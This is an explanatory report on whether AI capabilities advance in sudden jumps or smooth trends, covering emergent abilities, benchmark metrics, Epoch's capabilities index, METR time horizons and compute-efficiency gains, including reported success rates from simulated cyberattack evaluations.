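The pattern held beyond arithmetic. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, two metrics accounted for over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. One gave credit only if the answer matched the correct text exactly, and the other only if the model ranked the correct option first. Schaeffer and colleagues replaced the second metric with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities were from the truth, and the jumps disappeared for Google's LaMDA models. By choosing a strict metric, they also produced "emergent" abilities in image models,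 where they knew of no earlier reports.

Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, replied that the harsh metric is often the one people care about. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and 37 is no use. Partial credit can also give a high score to an answer that is far off. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers 2724 instead of 9724, which is wrong in only one digit but off by 7,000. Windows on Theory adds that much real work, especially reasoning, is a chain of steps in which a single mistake can ruin the result.

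Both sides can be right, because sudden success at whole tasks can be real even though Schaeffer and colleagues showed that the models had been improving gradually. People still dispute whether anyone could have used the smooth metric to forecast the sudden jump. In 2023, Wei had seen no substantial evidence that this was possible. Forecasting may be especially hard for tasks that nobody knows how to break into steps until a model has done them.

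In a more recent test, the same attempts showed a modest gain on one measure and a dramatic gain on another. In April 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, which includes a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, 38% more, and took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts. The number of complete takeovers is closer to what a network's owner would worry about than the average number of steps.

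### Sudden gains that survive a change of metric

Some sudden changes remain when researchers use smoother metrics. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 language models and compared their test scores with their pre-training loss, a measure of how badly they predicted ordinary text. On MMLU, a similar Chinese exam and two sets of math problems, the models did no better than chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. On the two exams, this turning point remained when the researchers used the Brier score or the probability of the correct answer. Scores then climbed gradually, so this was a change in slope rather than a jump, but it would still have surprised anyone who extrapolated from the weaker models.

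Luck in training can produce a real jump. Most studies train one model of each size, but Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models hundreds of times from different random starting points. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit ones. At many sizes they fell into two groups, one that could do it and one that mostly couldn't. The proportion that succeeded rose fairly smoothly with size. But someone who trained only one model of each size might see a jump, because they might get a failure at one size and a success at the next.

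The two groups still appeared under a continuous measure of error, so all-or-nothing scoring had not created them. Zhao and colleagues found the same split in a real language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They reset its last layers 80 times and retrained it on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When the questions made up 5% of the mix, most versions scored near zero. At 10% there were two groups, and above 20% every version scored at about chance level or better. However, the low group failed mainly because it couldn't answer in the multiple-choice format, so a jump that remains under a different metric can still consist largely of learning the test format.

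Other experiments have also found sudden changes on continuous measures. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers mixed invented biographies into a large body of web text. When the proportion of biographies was below a certain threshold, the model memorized almost nothing from them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. The threshold also appeared in a continuous measure of loss. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures changed suddenly at the same point in training.

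The strongest evidence against sharp jumps is a study by Sun and Wang, also described by Berti and colleagues. It examined two sets of public models, one of 1,186 and one of 4,569, and found no sharp transition with size on any of twelve benchmarks. This makes a universal threshold unlikely, but it doesn't rule out jumps in individual models. If different models jump at different sizes, the average over thousands of them will be smooth. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, concludes that the choice of metric explains some of the reported jumps but not all.

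### Floors and ceilings

The shape of the scoring curve can also hide progress. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 widely used benchmarks for saturation, meaning that the best models' scores are too close together to tell the models apart. It found high or very high saturation in 29. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that this can happen below 100%, so a test may have stopped being informative even though scores seem able to rise further.

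When scores are close to the maximum, the number of errors is more informative than the score. GPT-6 Astra scored only slightly higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-2, but it made a third fewer errors. Sol had scored almost perfectly on that test but very poorly on ARC-AGI-3.

The same thing happened in cybersecurity. Before April 2025, no model could complete the expert-level hacking exercises from the AI Security Institute (AISI). Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them but failed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial systems. A few weeks later, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier failures had given little idea of how close the model was to succeeding, because a model that completes nearly every step and one that completes none both score zero for finished attacks.

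Replacing old tests with new ones can therefore make steady progress look erratic. In the table, a model with an ability of 6 scores 88% on the easier test and 12% on the harder one. People who always watch the newest benchmark will see low scores followed by rapid rises, while people who keep watching an old one will think that progress has stopped.

### When a jump in the score is a jump in capability

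A jump in a benchmark score can be meaningfully compared with the past trend only if earlier models were already getting some questions right for reasons other than luck. AI Impacts' method divides the new gain by the past rate of progress. If every earlier model scored zero, that rate is zero, and even one correct answer would be infinitely far ahead of trend.

Rescoring the same answers with partial credit also helps. If the jump disappears, it may still be a jump in success at whole tasks, but it is not evidence that the underlying skill suddenly improved. If the jump remains, it could still be due to random variation. Suppose Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview had been equally good at the 32-step attack, and three of their twenty combined attempts had succeeded. Chance alone would have given Mythos Preview all three successes about one time in ten. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a review of 445 articles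 about benchmarks, of which only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.

An average score can also hide changes in performance. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, sorted questions by difficulty and found that, as models grew, changes on the easy questions at first canceled out changes on the hard ones. The overall score stayed flat, then rose sharply when performance on the easy questions began to improve again. Separate scores for the two groups would have shown changes much earlier.

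A jump is more convincing if the harness was the same before and after it, and if it also appears with differently worded prompts, in another answer format and on other tests of the same ability. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, adds a check on the mechanism, in which researchers find what changed inside the model to produce the new ability. They can then interfere with that part of the network and see whether the ability goes away. According to Berti and colleagues, most of the 137 emergent abilities that Wei and colleagues listed have never had such a test.

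## Combined indices and time horizons: a jump or a bend since 2024

Single benchmarks soon become too easy for the best models, so researchers combine the results of many tests into one scale to track progress for longer, as Epoch AI does with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, instead estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The argument about whether AI capabilities jumped in 2024 rests mainly on these two measures.

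### Putting different benchmarks on one scale

The ECI uses the same S-shaped curve that relates ability to score on a single test, with one more number to set how steep the curve is:

score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)).

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is the benchmark's discrimination, meaning how sharply scores on it rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%, whatever *α* is. Epoch estimates all three from the scores alone, choosing the values that together best reproduce those scores. The technique, item response theory, comes from exams in which different people answer different questions.

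Suppose models P and Q take a benchmark with *D* = 0 and *α* = 1. P scores 50%, so its capability is 0. Q scores 88%, so its capability is about 2, because σ(2) is 0.88. On a harder benchmark, Q scores 50%, so that benchmark's difficulty is 2. P is two units below that and scores 2%, so *α* is about 2, because σ(−4) is about 0.02. Model R takes only the harder benchmark and scores 88%. Solving 2(*C* − 2) = 2 gives R a capability of 3.

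R is therefore three units above P, although the two were never tested on the same benchmark. A rise from 50% to 88% corresponded to two units on the easier benchmark but only one on the harder benchmark, because the harder one separates models more sharply.

Epoch then stretches and shifts the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, gets 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, gets 150. These numbers are arbitrary (an earlier version of the index gave GPT-5 a score of 2.7), so GPT-5's 15% higher score doesn't mean it is 15% more capable. The index covers about 200 models and 50 benchmarks, and most models have results on fewer than half of the benchmarks.

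### Measuring difficulty in human hours

METR's equation is nearly the same. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write it as

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* log₂ *t*,

where *p* is the chance that a model completes a task that takes a skilled person time *t*, and *a* and *b* are numbers fitted to each model. At *p* = 50% the left side is zero. If *h* is the value of *t* at that point, which is the time horizon, the equation becomes

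*p* = σ(*b*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)).

The logarithm of the horizon replaces capability, and the logarithm of the time a human needs for the task replaces difficulty. With a horizon of 4 hours and *b* = 0.6, a model completes 77% of one-hour tasks and 23% of sixteen-hour tasks.

The main difference is that METR measures a task's difficulty by timing people, while Epoch estimates a benchmark's difficulty from AI models' scores. For most of the 228 tasks in the version METR used until mid-2026, several professionals tried the task, and METR averaged the times of those who succeeded. For the other 29%, it used an expert's estimate of the time. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the answers.

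A two-hour horizon doesn't mean a model works for two hours or can do half of all two-hour jobs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Epoch's three analyses

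Epoch AI first looked for a break using 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, 17 of which had set a new record on the ECI. It compared one straight line through the records with two lines that met at a break, and tried 5,000 possible break dates. April 8, 2024 fit best. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 a year afterward. A standard measure that penalizes extra complexity favored the two lines over the single line by about 13 to 1.

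The date and size of the change are much less certain. When the researchers repeated the analysis on random resamples of the data, the 90% range was March 2023 to August 2024 for the break and 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speedup. They didn't compare the broken line with a smooth exponential. They also required the two lines to meet, so the method could detect a bend but not a jump.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) dropped that requirement. It covers four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of math benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, which gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data, checked how well each predicted the next six months, then added another release and repeated both steps.

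On the first three measures, two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions. The reasoning models had a "one-off jump" and a trend two to three times as steep as that of the other models. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the exact shape is still uncertain. WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. Epoch suggested that companies had not trained their models for such restricted conditions, but it also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models.

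In the September 2026 version of Epoch AI's two lines, scores rise 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for other models. On September 12, 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, the line for reasoning models stood at 137.3 and the line for other models at about 132.6. That jump of 4.7 points equals about nine months of progress at the old rate of 6 points a year. The better of the two new models, o1-mini, scored 136.6, which was within the 90% prediction range around the line for other models.

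The table extends the older line and shows how far ahead of it later record holders were.

| Model | Release | Older trend | Actual score | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 132.6 | 136.6 | 0.6 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 134.3 | 142.7 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138.4 | 150.0 | 1.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 143.7 | 162.5 | 2.9 |

The values in the last column keep growing, as they would after a bend but not after a jump alone. So in 2024 the ECI shows a small jump of less than a year and a bend that soon had a much larger effect.

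The bend may look larger than it is because the older trend begins with GPT-4 in March 2023, after which the record barely moved for almost a year. In Epoch AI's first dataset, the record had risen from 109 in December 2021 to 126 with GPT-4, or about 13 points a year, nearly as fast as after 2024. So part of the bend could be the end of a lull. But Epoch AI warns that its estimates from before 2023 are very uncertain, and the 90% range for the December 2021 record holder, Google's GLaM, is 89 to 116.

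It is unclear whether a second bend has followed. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's study of Anthropic found the pace of progress had roughly doubled since October 2025. The public ECI record rose at about 18 points a year from October 2025 to June 2026, but then stayed flat until at least mid-August, which brought the average back to about 14.

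### Horizons of up to 27 hours

METR's first data, from March 2025, showed the time horizon doubling about every seven months since 2019. With a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) again got a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period, but the points fit a straight line slightly less well because the doubling time had shortened. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) estimated it at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025. The post also noted that much larger training runs had not produced any very large jumps.

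*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, November 20, 2026) put the doubling time for time horizons at about 3.6 months. Public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

| Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2024 | about 185 days | 3.9 times |
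| 2025, to August | about 135 days | 6.5 times |
| Reported in November 2026 | about 110 days | 10 times |

The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks, but the direction is clear. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, had estimated tenfold growth per year and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies could no longer increase one kind of training so quickly. METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet.

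Results for single models have sometimes looked like jumps. In February 2026, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from about five hours for Opus 4.5 two and a half months earlier. At the 2025 rate of progress, that increase put Opus 4.6 about three months ahead of trend. But Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, which is wide because few tasks were long enough to test such a strong model. The interval covers everything from almost no progress since Opus 4.5 to more than a year of it.

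In January, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, based on the old trend plus a little for the recent speedup. By March, Cotra thought this was much too low, but in November METR reported a horizon of 27 hours on a different set of tasks. That is close to the January prediction, whereas a jump should have made a forecast based on the old trend far too low.

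The speedup may also be limited to work that a computer can check. METR's November update included tasks that require judgment, such as designing a new test for AI models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch makes a similar point about its own three accelerating measures, which mostly cover math and programming.

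### What a ten-year jump would take

AI Impacts counted a departure from the trend as a discontinuity only if it amounted to at least ten years of progress. At 14 points a year, a new model would have to score 140 points above its predicted ECI score to qualify. A model released right after Claude Fable 5 would need a score of about 302. Fable 5 is only 108 points above the lowest-scoring model in Epoch's September table, a small model from 2023 that scored 54.

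Even at the slower rate of about 6 points a year, the first reasoning models would have needed to score nearly 200 in September 2024, more than 60 points above trend, to count as a discontinuous jump. The largest step between records since GPT-4 was 6.6 points, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1-mini.

The ten-year threshold is even less realistic for time horizons. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, ten years contain about 33 doublings, which multiply the horizon by about ten billion. A model ten years ahead of a 27-hour trend would have to complete tasks that take a person about 30 million years. The absence of a ten-year jump is therefore weak evidence that progress has been smooth. A one-year jump is more useful to look for. It would require an ECI score 14 points higher than predicted or a time horizon ten times as long as predicted, and neither measure has shown such a jump since the bend.

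### Order without distance

All these calculations assume that a point on the ECI, or a doubling of the time horizon, represents the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale. The most serious objection, made by a critic on an online forum in 2026, is that nobody has shown this. Results can show that one model is better than another without showing how much better, just as the finishing order of a race doesn't show the gaps between the runners. If the units are unequal, steady progress can look like a bend, and a real jump can look like a small step.

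The ECI's units depend on σ, which is chosen by convention. With the logistic curve that Epoch uses, going from 50% to 88% on a benchmark counts for almost exactly as much as going from 88% to 98%. With another common S-shaped curve, based on the normal distribution, the second step counts for about a quarter less than the first. Both curves can fit the scores about equally well.

This choice probably matters little for the broad trend. ECI scores have a correlation of about 0.97 with the models' ranking, so the graph would look much the same if it showed only ranks. The critic took this as a warning, because ranks are a bad measure of how fast models improve. If a company split one strong new model into ten small releases, the record would rise by ten ranks instead of one.

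Even if everyone agreed on the curve, the index would still measure how likely models are to answer benchmark questions correctly, and the relation between that and being good at mathematics or programming could have almost any rising shape.

The ECI and time horizons show nearly the same trend, but their units make it look different. On the usual graphs, the ECI rises in a fairly straight line while time horizons curve sharply upward. The table uses Epoch's September ECI scores and the METR horizons in its first dataset.

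| Model | ECI | Time horizon | Doublings since GPT-4 | ECI points since GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 126.2 | 5 minutes | 0 | 0 |
| o1-preview | 135.8 | 22 minutes | 2.1 | 9.6 |
| o3 | 147.1 | 91 minutes | 4.1 | 20.9 |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 137 minutes | 4.7 | 23.8 |

Each doubling of the time horizon goes with a gain of about five ECI points, so 14 points a year corresponds to a doubling about every four months, close to the rate in METR's data for 2025. The same models may therefore show steady progress when measured in ECI points and exponential progress when measured by time horizon.

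Treating time horizons as amounts of capability gives strange results. METR put Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 at 719, so the step between them would be larger than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. The critic suggested that the time people need for a task may grow exponentially with its difficulty. On tasks taken from METR's code, for instance, METR's engineers were about ten times as fast as outside contractors, but few people would call them ten times as capable. If the critic is right, exponential growth in time horizons means roughly steady growth in ability.

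One can also reply that hours of human work are worth measuring for their own sake. If the longest task that models can usually finish doubles every 3.6 months, that matters however it relates to "capability", and the doubling time doesn't depend much on exactly how the human work was timed. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the human times to allow for failed attempts and uncertain estimates. The horizons rose by 28% to 47% when failed attempts counted, but the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. The check did not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to better engineers, which would have made it underestimate how long those tasks are and could affect the doubling time too.

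### Did harder tests create the bend?

The objection is most specific about 2024. Both scales join a set of easier tests to a set of harder ones, and on both scales the best models passed the point where the two sets meet at about the time of the bend.

About a quarter of the tasks in METR's older set were very short, each a single software action. Most of the rest were longer and required many such actions in a row. As models improve, their success rate rises more suddenly on long tasks than on single actions, so long tasks should separate models more sharply. If models improved at a constant rate, their scores would rise slowly on the short tasks and quickly on the long ones. The raw score did start rising faster at about the point where models had mastered the short tasks.

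Changing the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeds at every short task it failed surprisingly lowers its time horizon by about 25%, which supports this account. METR's method fits one curve to short and long tasks together. Without the failures on short tasks, the curve is steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

Something similar may have happened to the ECI. Many new benchmarks have appeared since the start of 2024, mainly in math, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strongest. Their fitted discrimination, *α*, is on average about 1.5 times that of the older benchmarks. The formula is supposed to correct for this difference, as it did for models P, Q and R, but Epoch's fitting procedure also pulls the *α* values toward each other. Without that pull, the newer benchmarks' *α* values are about twice those of the older ones.

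A rough calculation suggests this is too small to explain the whole bend. If the newer benchmarks are really twice as steep and the index treats them as 1.5 times as steep, it overstates gains on them by a third. Correcting for that lowers 14 points a year to 10.5, still well above 6. The shift toward math and coding could explain some of the remaining difference, but nobody has measured how much.

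Epoch's four-way comparison doesn't settle the matter. WeirdML V2, the only measure without a bend, is a single benchmark with no join, as the critic's account would predict. But it also has the least data from before reasoning models and is the least like the tasks that companies train for. The math index has a bend, but it too joins an older, less discriminating benchmark to newer ones.

Nguyen and Fithian tested a related assumption, that each doubling of the time a task takes humans adds the same amount of difficulty for AI. They used data from 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks and let difficulty rise with human time along a curve of any shape. Each doubling added roughly the same difficulty over most of the range, but very little between 2 and 30 minutes. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although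 both are tenfold increases.

The best models passed through the flat stretch in 2023 and 2024, just before the bend, but it did not create the speedup in METR's graph. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into hours, and after rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). However, they assumed that all tasks separate strong models from weak ones equally sharply, so their result can't rule out the critic's explanation.

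### What survives a change of scale

Stretching some parts of a scale and squeezing others can turn any steadily rising record into a straight line, or put a bend anywhere in it. The figures of 6 and 14 points a year therefore depend on the choice of scale, as does the nine-month jump of September 2024. The order of the models and their release dates don't depend on it, and they allow a cruder test, which Sempere used for the *Great Eastern*, of how long it took for something better to appear.

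GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that, as of July 2026, o1 had the next longest lead, a little over three months. The first reasoning models had a longer lead over models without built-in reasoning, none of which beat o1-mini's score until GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025, five and a half months after o1-mini.

These intervals depend on when companies release their models, and the models' ranking is not completely certain either. In Epoch's first dataset, Gemini 3 Pro was two points ahead of GPT-5.2. By September 2026, after Epoch had added more benchmarks and results, Gemini 3 Pro was slightly behind.

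Still, whatever the units, a large jump by one developer should have left a long gap before anyone else caught up. The longest gap came before 2024, so the dates are good evidence against a jump of that kind. They can't rule out a jump that several companies made at nearly the same time, and they don't show how fast the leaders were improving. The evidence for a bend still depends on the units. The bend is probably real, since two differently built scales show it and the known distortions look too small to remove it, but a doubling of the pace is only a rough estimate. A better estimate would need one set of tasks that separate stronger models from weaker ones about equally well and that suit models from both before and after 2024. Epoch says the main limit on its analysis is the shortage of benchmarks with such a wide range.

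## Jumps per unit of compute

The ECI and time horizons measure how capable models are, regardless of the resources used to build them. A jump per unit of computing power (compute) requires a new model to be far more capable than the earlier relationship between compute and capability would predict from its training compute. A developer can't produce such a jump just by using more compute.

### Effective compute

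A model's performance usually rises predictably with its training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train it), so researchers can rate a new method by how much extra compute would have had the same effect. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, call this the compute-equivalent gain. They measure how well a model with training compute *C* performs with the new method, then estimate *C*′, the training compute that the old method would need to perform equally well. The gain is *C*′/*C*.

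Suppose an old method scores 40% after 10²⁴ operations and 50% after 10²⁵, and a new method scores 50% after 10²⁴. The new method reaches 50% with a tenth of the compute, so the gain is 10. Effective compute is actual compute multiplied by this gain, so the new model's effective compute is 10²⁵ operations.

The calculation only requires two models to perform equally well, so stretching or squeezing the capability scale doesn't change the result. That avoids the main objection to ECI points. But the gain can still differ between benchmarks, and between low and high scores on the same benchmark. If nobody has trained an old-style model with *C*′ operations, researchers also have to guess how the old curve continues. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* warns that a very large gain may refer to a training run that is impossible because there isn't enough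 data.

Distillation, training a small model on the output of a larger one, is hard to classify. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of the language model BERT for about 3% of the compute. That is a more than thirtyfold gain in compute efficiency, but it required training BERT first. Distillation reduces the compute needed for existing capabilities but doesn't give the developer of the largest model any new ones.

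### Turning a gain into years

If effective compute grows by a factor of *G* every year, a gain of factor *M* is worth

ln *M* / ln *G* years.

This is AI Impacts' formula for an exponential trend, with ln *G* as the growth rate. As before, only the gain beyond the trend counts. If better methods normally triple efficiency every year, a year whose only advance is a threefold gain is exactly on trend.

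*G* is the yearly growth in actual compute multiplied by the yearly growth in efficiency. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for leading language models grows 5 times a year. Efficiency growth is much less certain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares estimates from image recognition, language modeling and the price of running models, which range from about 2.5 to 3.2 times a year. A threefold gain would make *G* 15. Epoch AI's best guess for efficiency, which includes improvements made after the main training run, is 10 times a year, which would make *G* about 50. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) multiplies 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for higher spending and 3 for better algorithms, and rounds the result down to 10.

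| *G* | Tenfold gain | Thousandfold gain | Gain needed for a ten-year jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 months | 3.0 years | 10 billion |
| 15 | 10 months | 2.6 years | about 580 billion |
| 50 | 7 months | 1.8 years | about 10¹⁷ |

A ten-year jump is as unrealistic here as it is for time horizons. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that effective compute grew about 22-billion-fold from 2014 to 2023. At *G* = 15, a ten-year jump would require a single advance more than twenty times as large as that growth. A one-year jump requires a gain equal to *G*.

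The range for *G* could be wider still. Epoch AI's 80% interval for efficiency gains runs from 2 to 50 times a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found that the compute needed to match a capability that some model already had fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* found a gain of only 1.6 times a year with data and model size held fixed. The rate is hard to estimate partly because few developers publish their training compute, so a single pair of models can produce an absurd result. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the compute. Over a year, that rate would multiply efficiency by 5¹², or about 240 million.

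The size of a jump also depends on which trend it is compared with. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the neural-network design introduced in 2017 that nearly all language models now use, was worth a 7.2-fold gain in effective compute, which they equated with nearly two years of progress in algorithms. But actual compute was growing quickly too, and effective compute as a whole grew about 14-fold a year in that period, so the same gain was worth only about nine months of total growth. The two-year figure measures how unusual the transformer was as an invention, and the nine-month figure measures how far it moved the best models ahead.

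### The size of single advances

Most new methods bring small gains. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that leading companies often find improvements equivalent to using about 1.2 times as much compute, sometimes 2 times and occasionally 10 times. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) quotes him and describes an experiment on a small version of GPT-2, in which three well-known improvements that work at any scale were together equivalent to about 3.5 times as much compute.

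Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed improvements from a small modern transformer one at a time. Most improved compute efficiency by less than a factor of 2. The combined gain over an LSTM, the older design that transformers replaced, was a factor of 7.9, while multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7. Improvements overlap, so a forecaster who multiplies the published gains of several new methods will expect too large a jump.

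Better data may have mattered more than better algorithms. Patel and Han, in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), trained small models with the public methods and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ operations, the newer data was worth a factor of 12.0 in compute and the newer methods a factor of 3.7. Both gains were spread over six years, so neither was a jump. Patel and Han caution that filtering data may help large models less, because they have the capacity to learn from poorer text.

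Reasoning models are the largest recent advance with a published estimate. Epoch AI compared OpenAI's o1 with GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, and found a gain of about 9 on a test of graduate-level science questions. Across several models and tests, the gain was roughly 10, with wide uncertainty. At *G* = 15, a gain of 10 equals about ten months of progress, close to the nine months by which the ECI line for reasoning models was ahead of the older line in September 2024. The two estimates use many of the same kinds of tests, so they are not fully independent. There was hardly any gain on a test of creative writing or on one of guessing where a photo was taken.

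A tenfold gain in compute efficiency in one model is weak evidence of a discontinuous jump, because efficiency varies widely between models. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) examined 809 models released between 2022 and early 2025. It found that, even after adjusting for developer and release period, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as compute-efficient as those at the 10th. If these differences follow a bell curve, about one model in eighteen would beat its expected efficiency by a factor of 10. A real jump should therefore appear in several models and persist.

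### Gains that grow with scale

The small gains in these experiments are hard to reconcile with the estimated total. Ho and colleagues estimated that language models became about 22,000 times as efficient in roughly a decade, but Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a 100-fold gain in small models.

Gundlach and colleagues' explanation is that the gains from a few advances grow with scale. In their experiments, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM was a factor of 7.9 at an easy level of performance and 29 at a harder one, which took more compute to reach. Extending the two curves to the amounts of training compute used in 2023 gave an early transformer an advantage of 352. Chinchilla scaling, which corrected how developers divide compute between model size and training data, improved efficiency by a factor of 3.7. Together the two advances made up 88% of the progress they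 could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress has been "more punctuated" than a smooth exponential.

The evidence for this is thin at large scales. The biggest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the LSTM runs used fewer than 10¹⁷ operations, so the figure for 2023 extrapolates the curves by about five powers of ten. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimated efficiency from combined benchmark results, included too few models to show whether gains depend on scale. Epoch AI takes the explanation seriously but thinks better data accounts for much of the total gain.

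If the explanation is right, a single idea can produce years of apparently steady progress. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of transformers that all use the same "mixture of experts" design, in which only part of the network works on each word. As training budgets grow, their advantage over an LSTM rises by about 63% a year, while their advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of 2. The comparison with the LSTM shows exponential progress even if nobody invents anything after the first year.

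An advance of this kind helps little at small compute budgets and more at larger ones, so it normally appears as a bend in the trend. It can appear as a jump if a large budget is available from the start.

### Overhang

Researchers use "overhang" for computing capacity that exists before anyone knows a method that can make full use of it. Suppose a new method is no better than the old one at 10²⁰ operations, but its advantage grows as the 0.35th power of compute, roughly as the transformer's did over the LSTM. If developers find the method when their largest budget is 10²⁰ operations, and that budget grows fivefold a year, the advantage rises by about 76% a year. It reaches a factor of about 126 after almost nine years, when the budget is 10²⁶. If developers can already run 10²⁶ operations when they find the method, they can get the same factor of 126 with their next training run, which equals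 1.8 years of progress at *G* = 15.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a more extreme case with the formula

capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*,

where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. If *A* is 10 and *T* is 1,000, capability is 10,000. Improving the algorithms to 1,000 multiplies capability by a hundred with no new hardware, but improving them further does nothing until *T* grows. If *T* had been only 10 to begin with, even the first improvement would have been useless. So in this model, the unused capacity limits the size of the jump.

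The usual reply is that a weaker version of the method would have used the capacity first. Developers compete, so a first version that gave only a factor of 2 would already be worth adopting. Later versions might add a factor of 3 and then a factor of 4. The total gain could still be large, but it would arrive in steps. Epoch AI makes a related point when it asks why nobody has already found large gains if they are available at today's scale.

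That depends on whether the weaker versions look promising. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some algorithms could make small models worse and large ones better, so researchers who test ideas only on small models would discard them. Multi-query attention, which saves memory, is a milder case. According to Josephson, researchers tried it mainly on small models in 2019, when memory was not a major concern, and its value became clear only as models grew. Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI might advance, objected that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress hasn't slowed even though fewer groups can afford the largest runs. Josephson answered that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, enough to reveal many of these effects.

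Reasoning models offer some support for both sides of the argument. Epoch AI thinks reasoning training would probably have been wasted on a model as small as GPT-2 but became very important at the scale of GPT-4. GPT-4 came out a year and a half before o1, so there was probably some overhang. But chain-of-thought prompting, a weaker version of the idea, had already used part of it. This technique, which asks a model to work through a problem step by step, was in use by 2022. Davidson and colleagues estimated that on many benchmarks it improved performance as much as increasing training compute more than ninefold.

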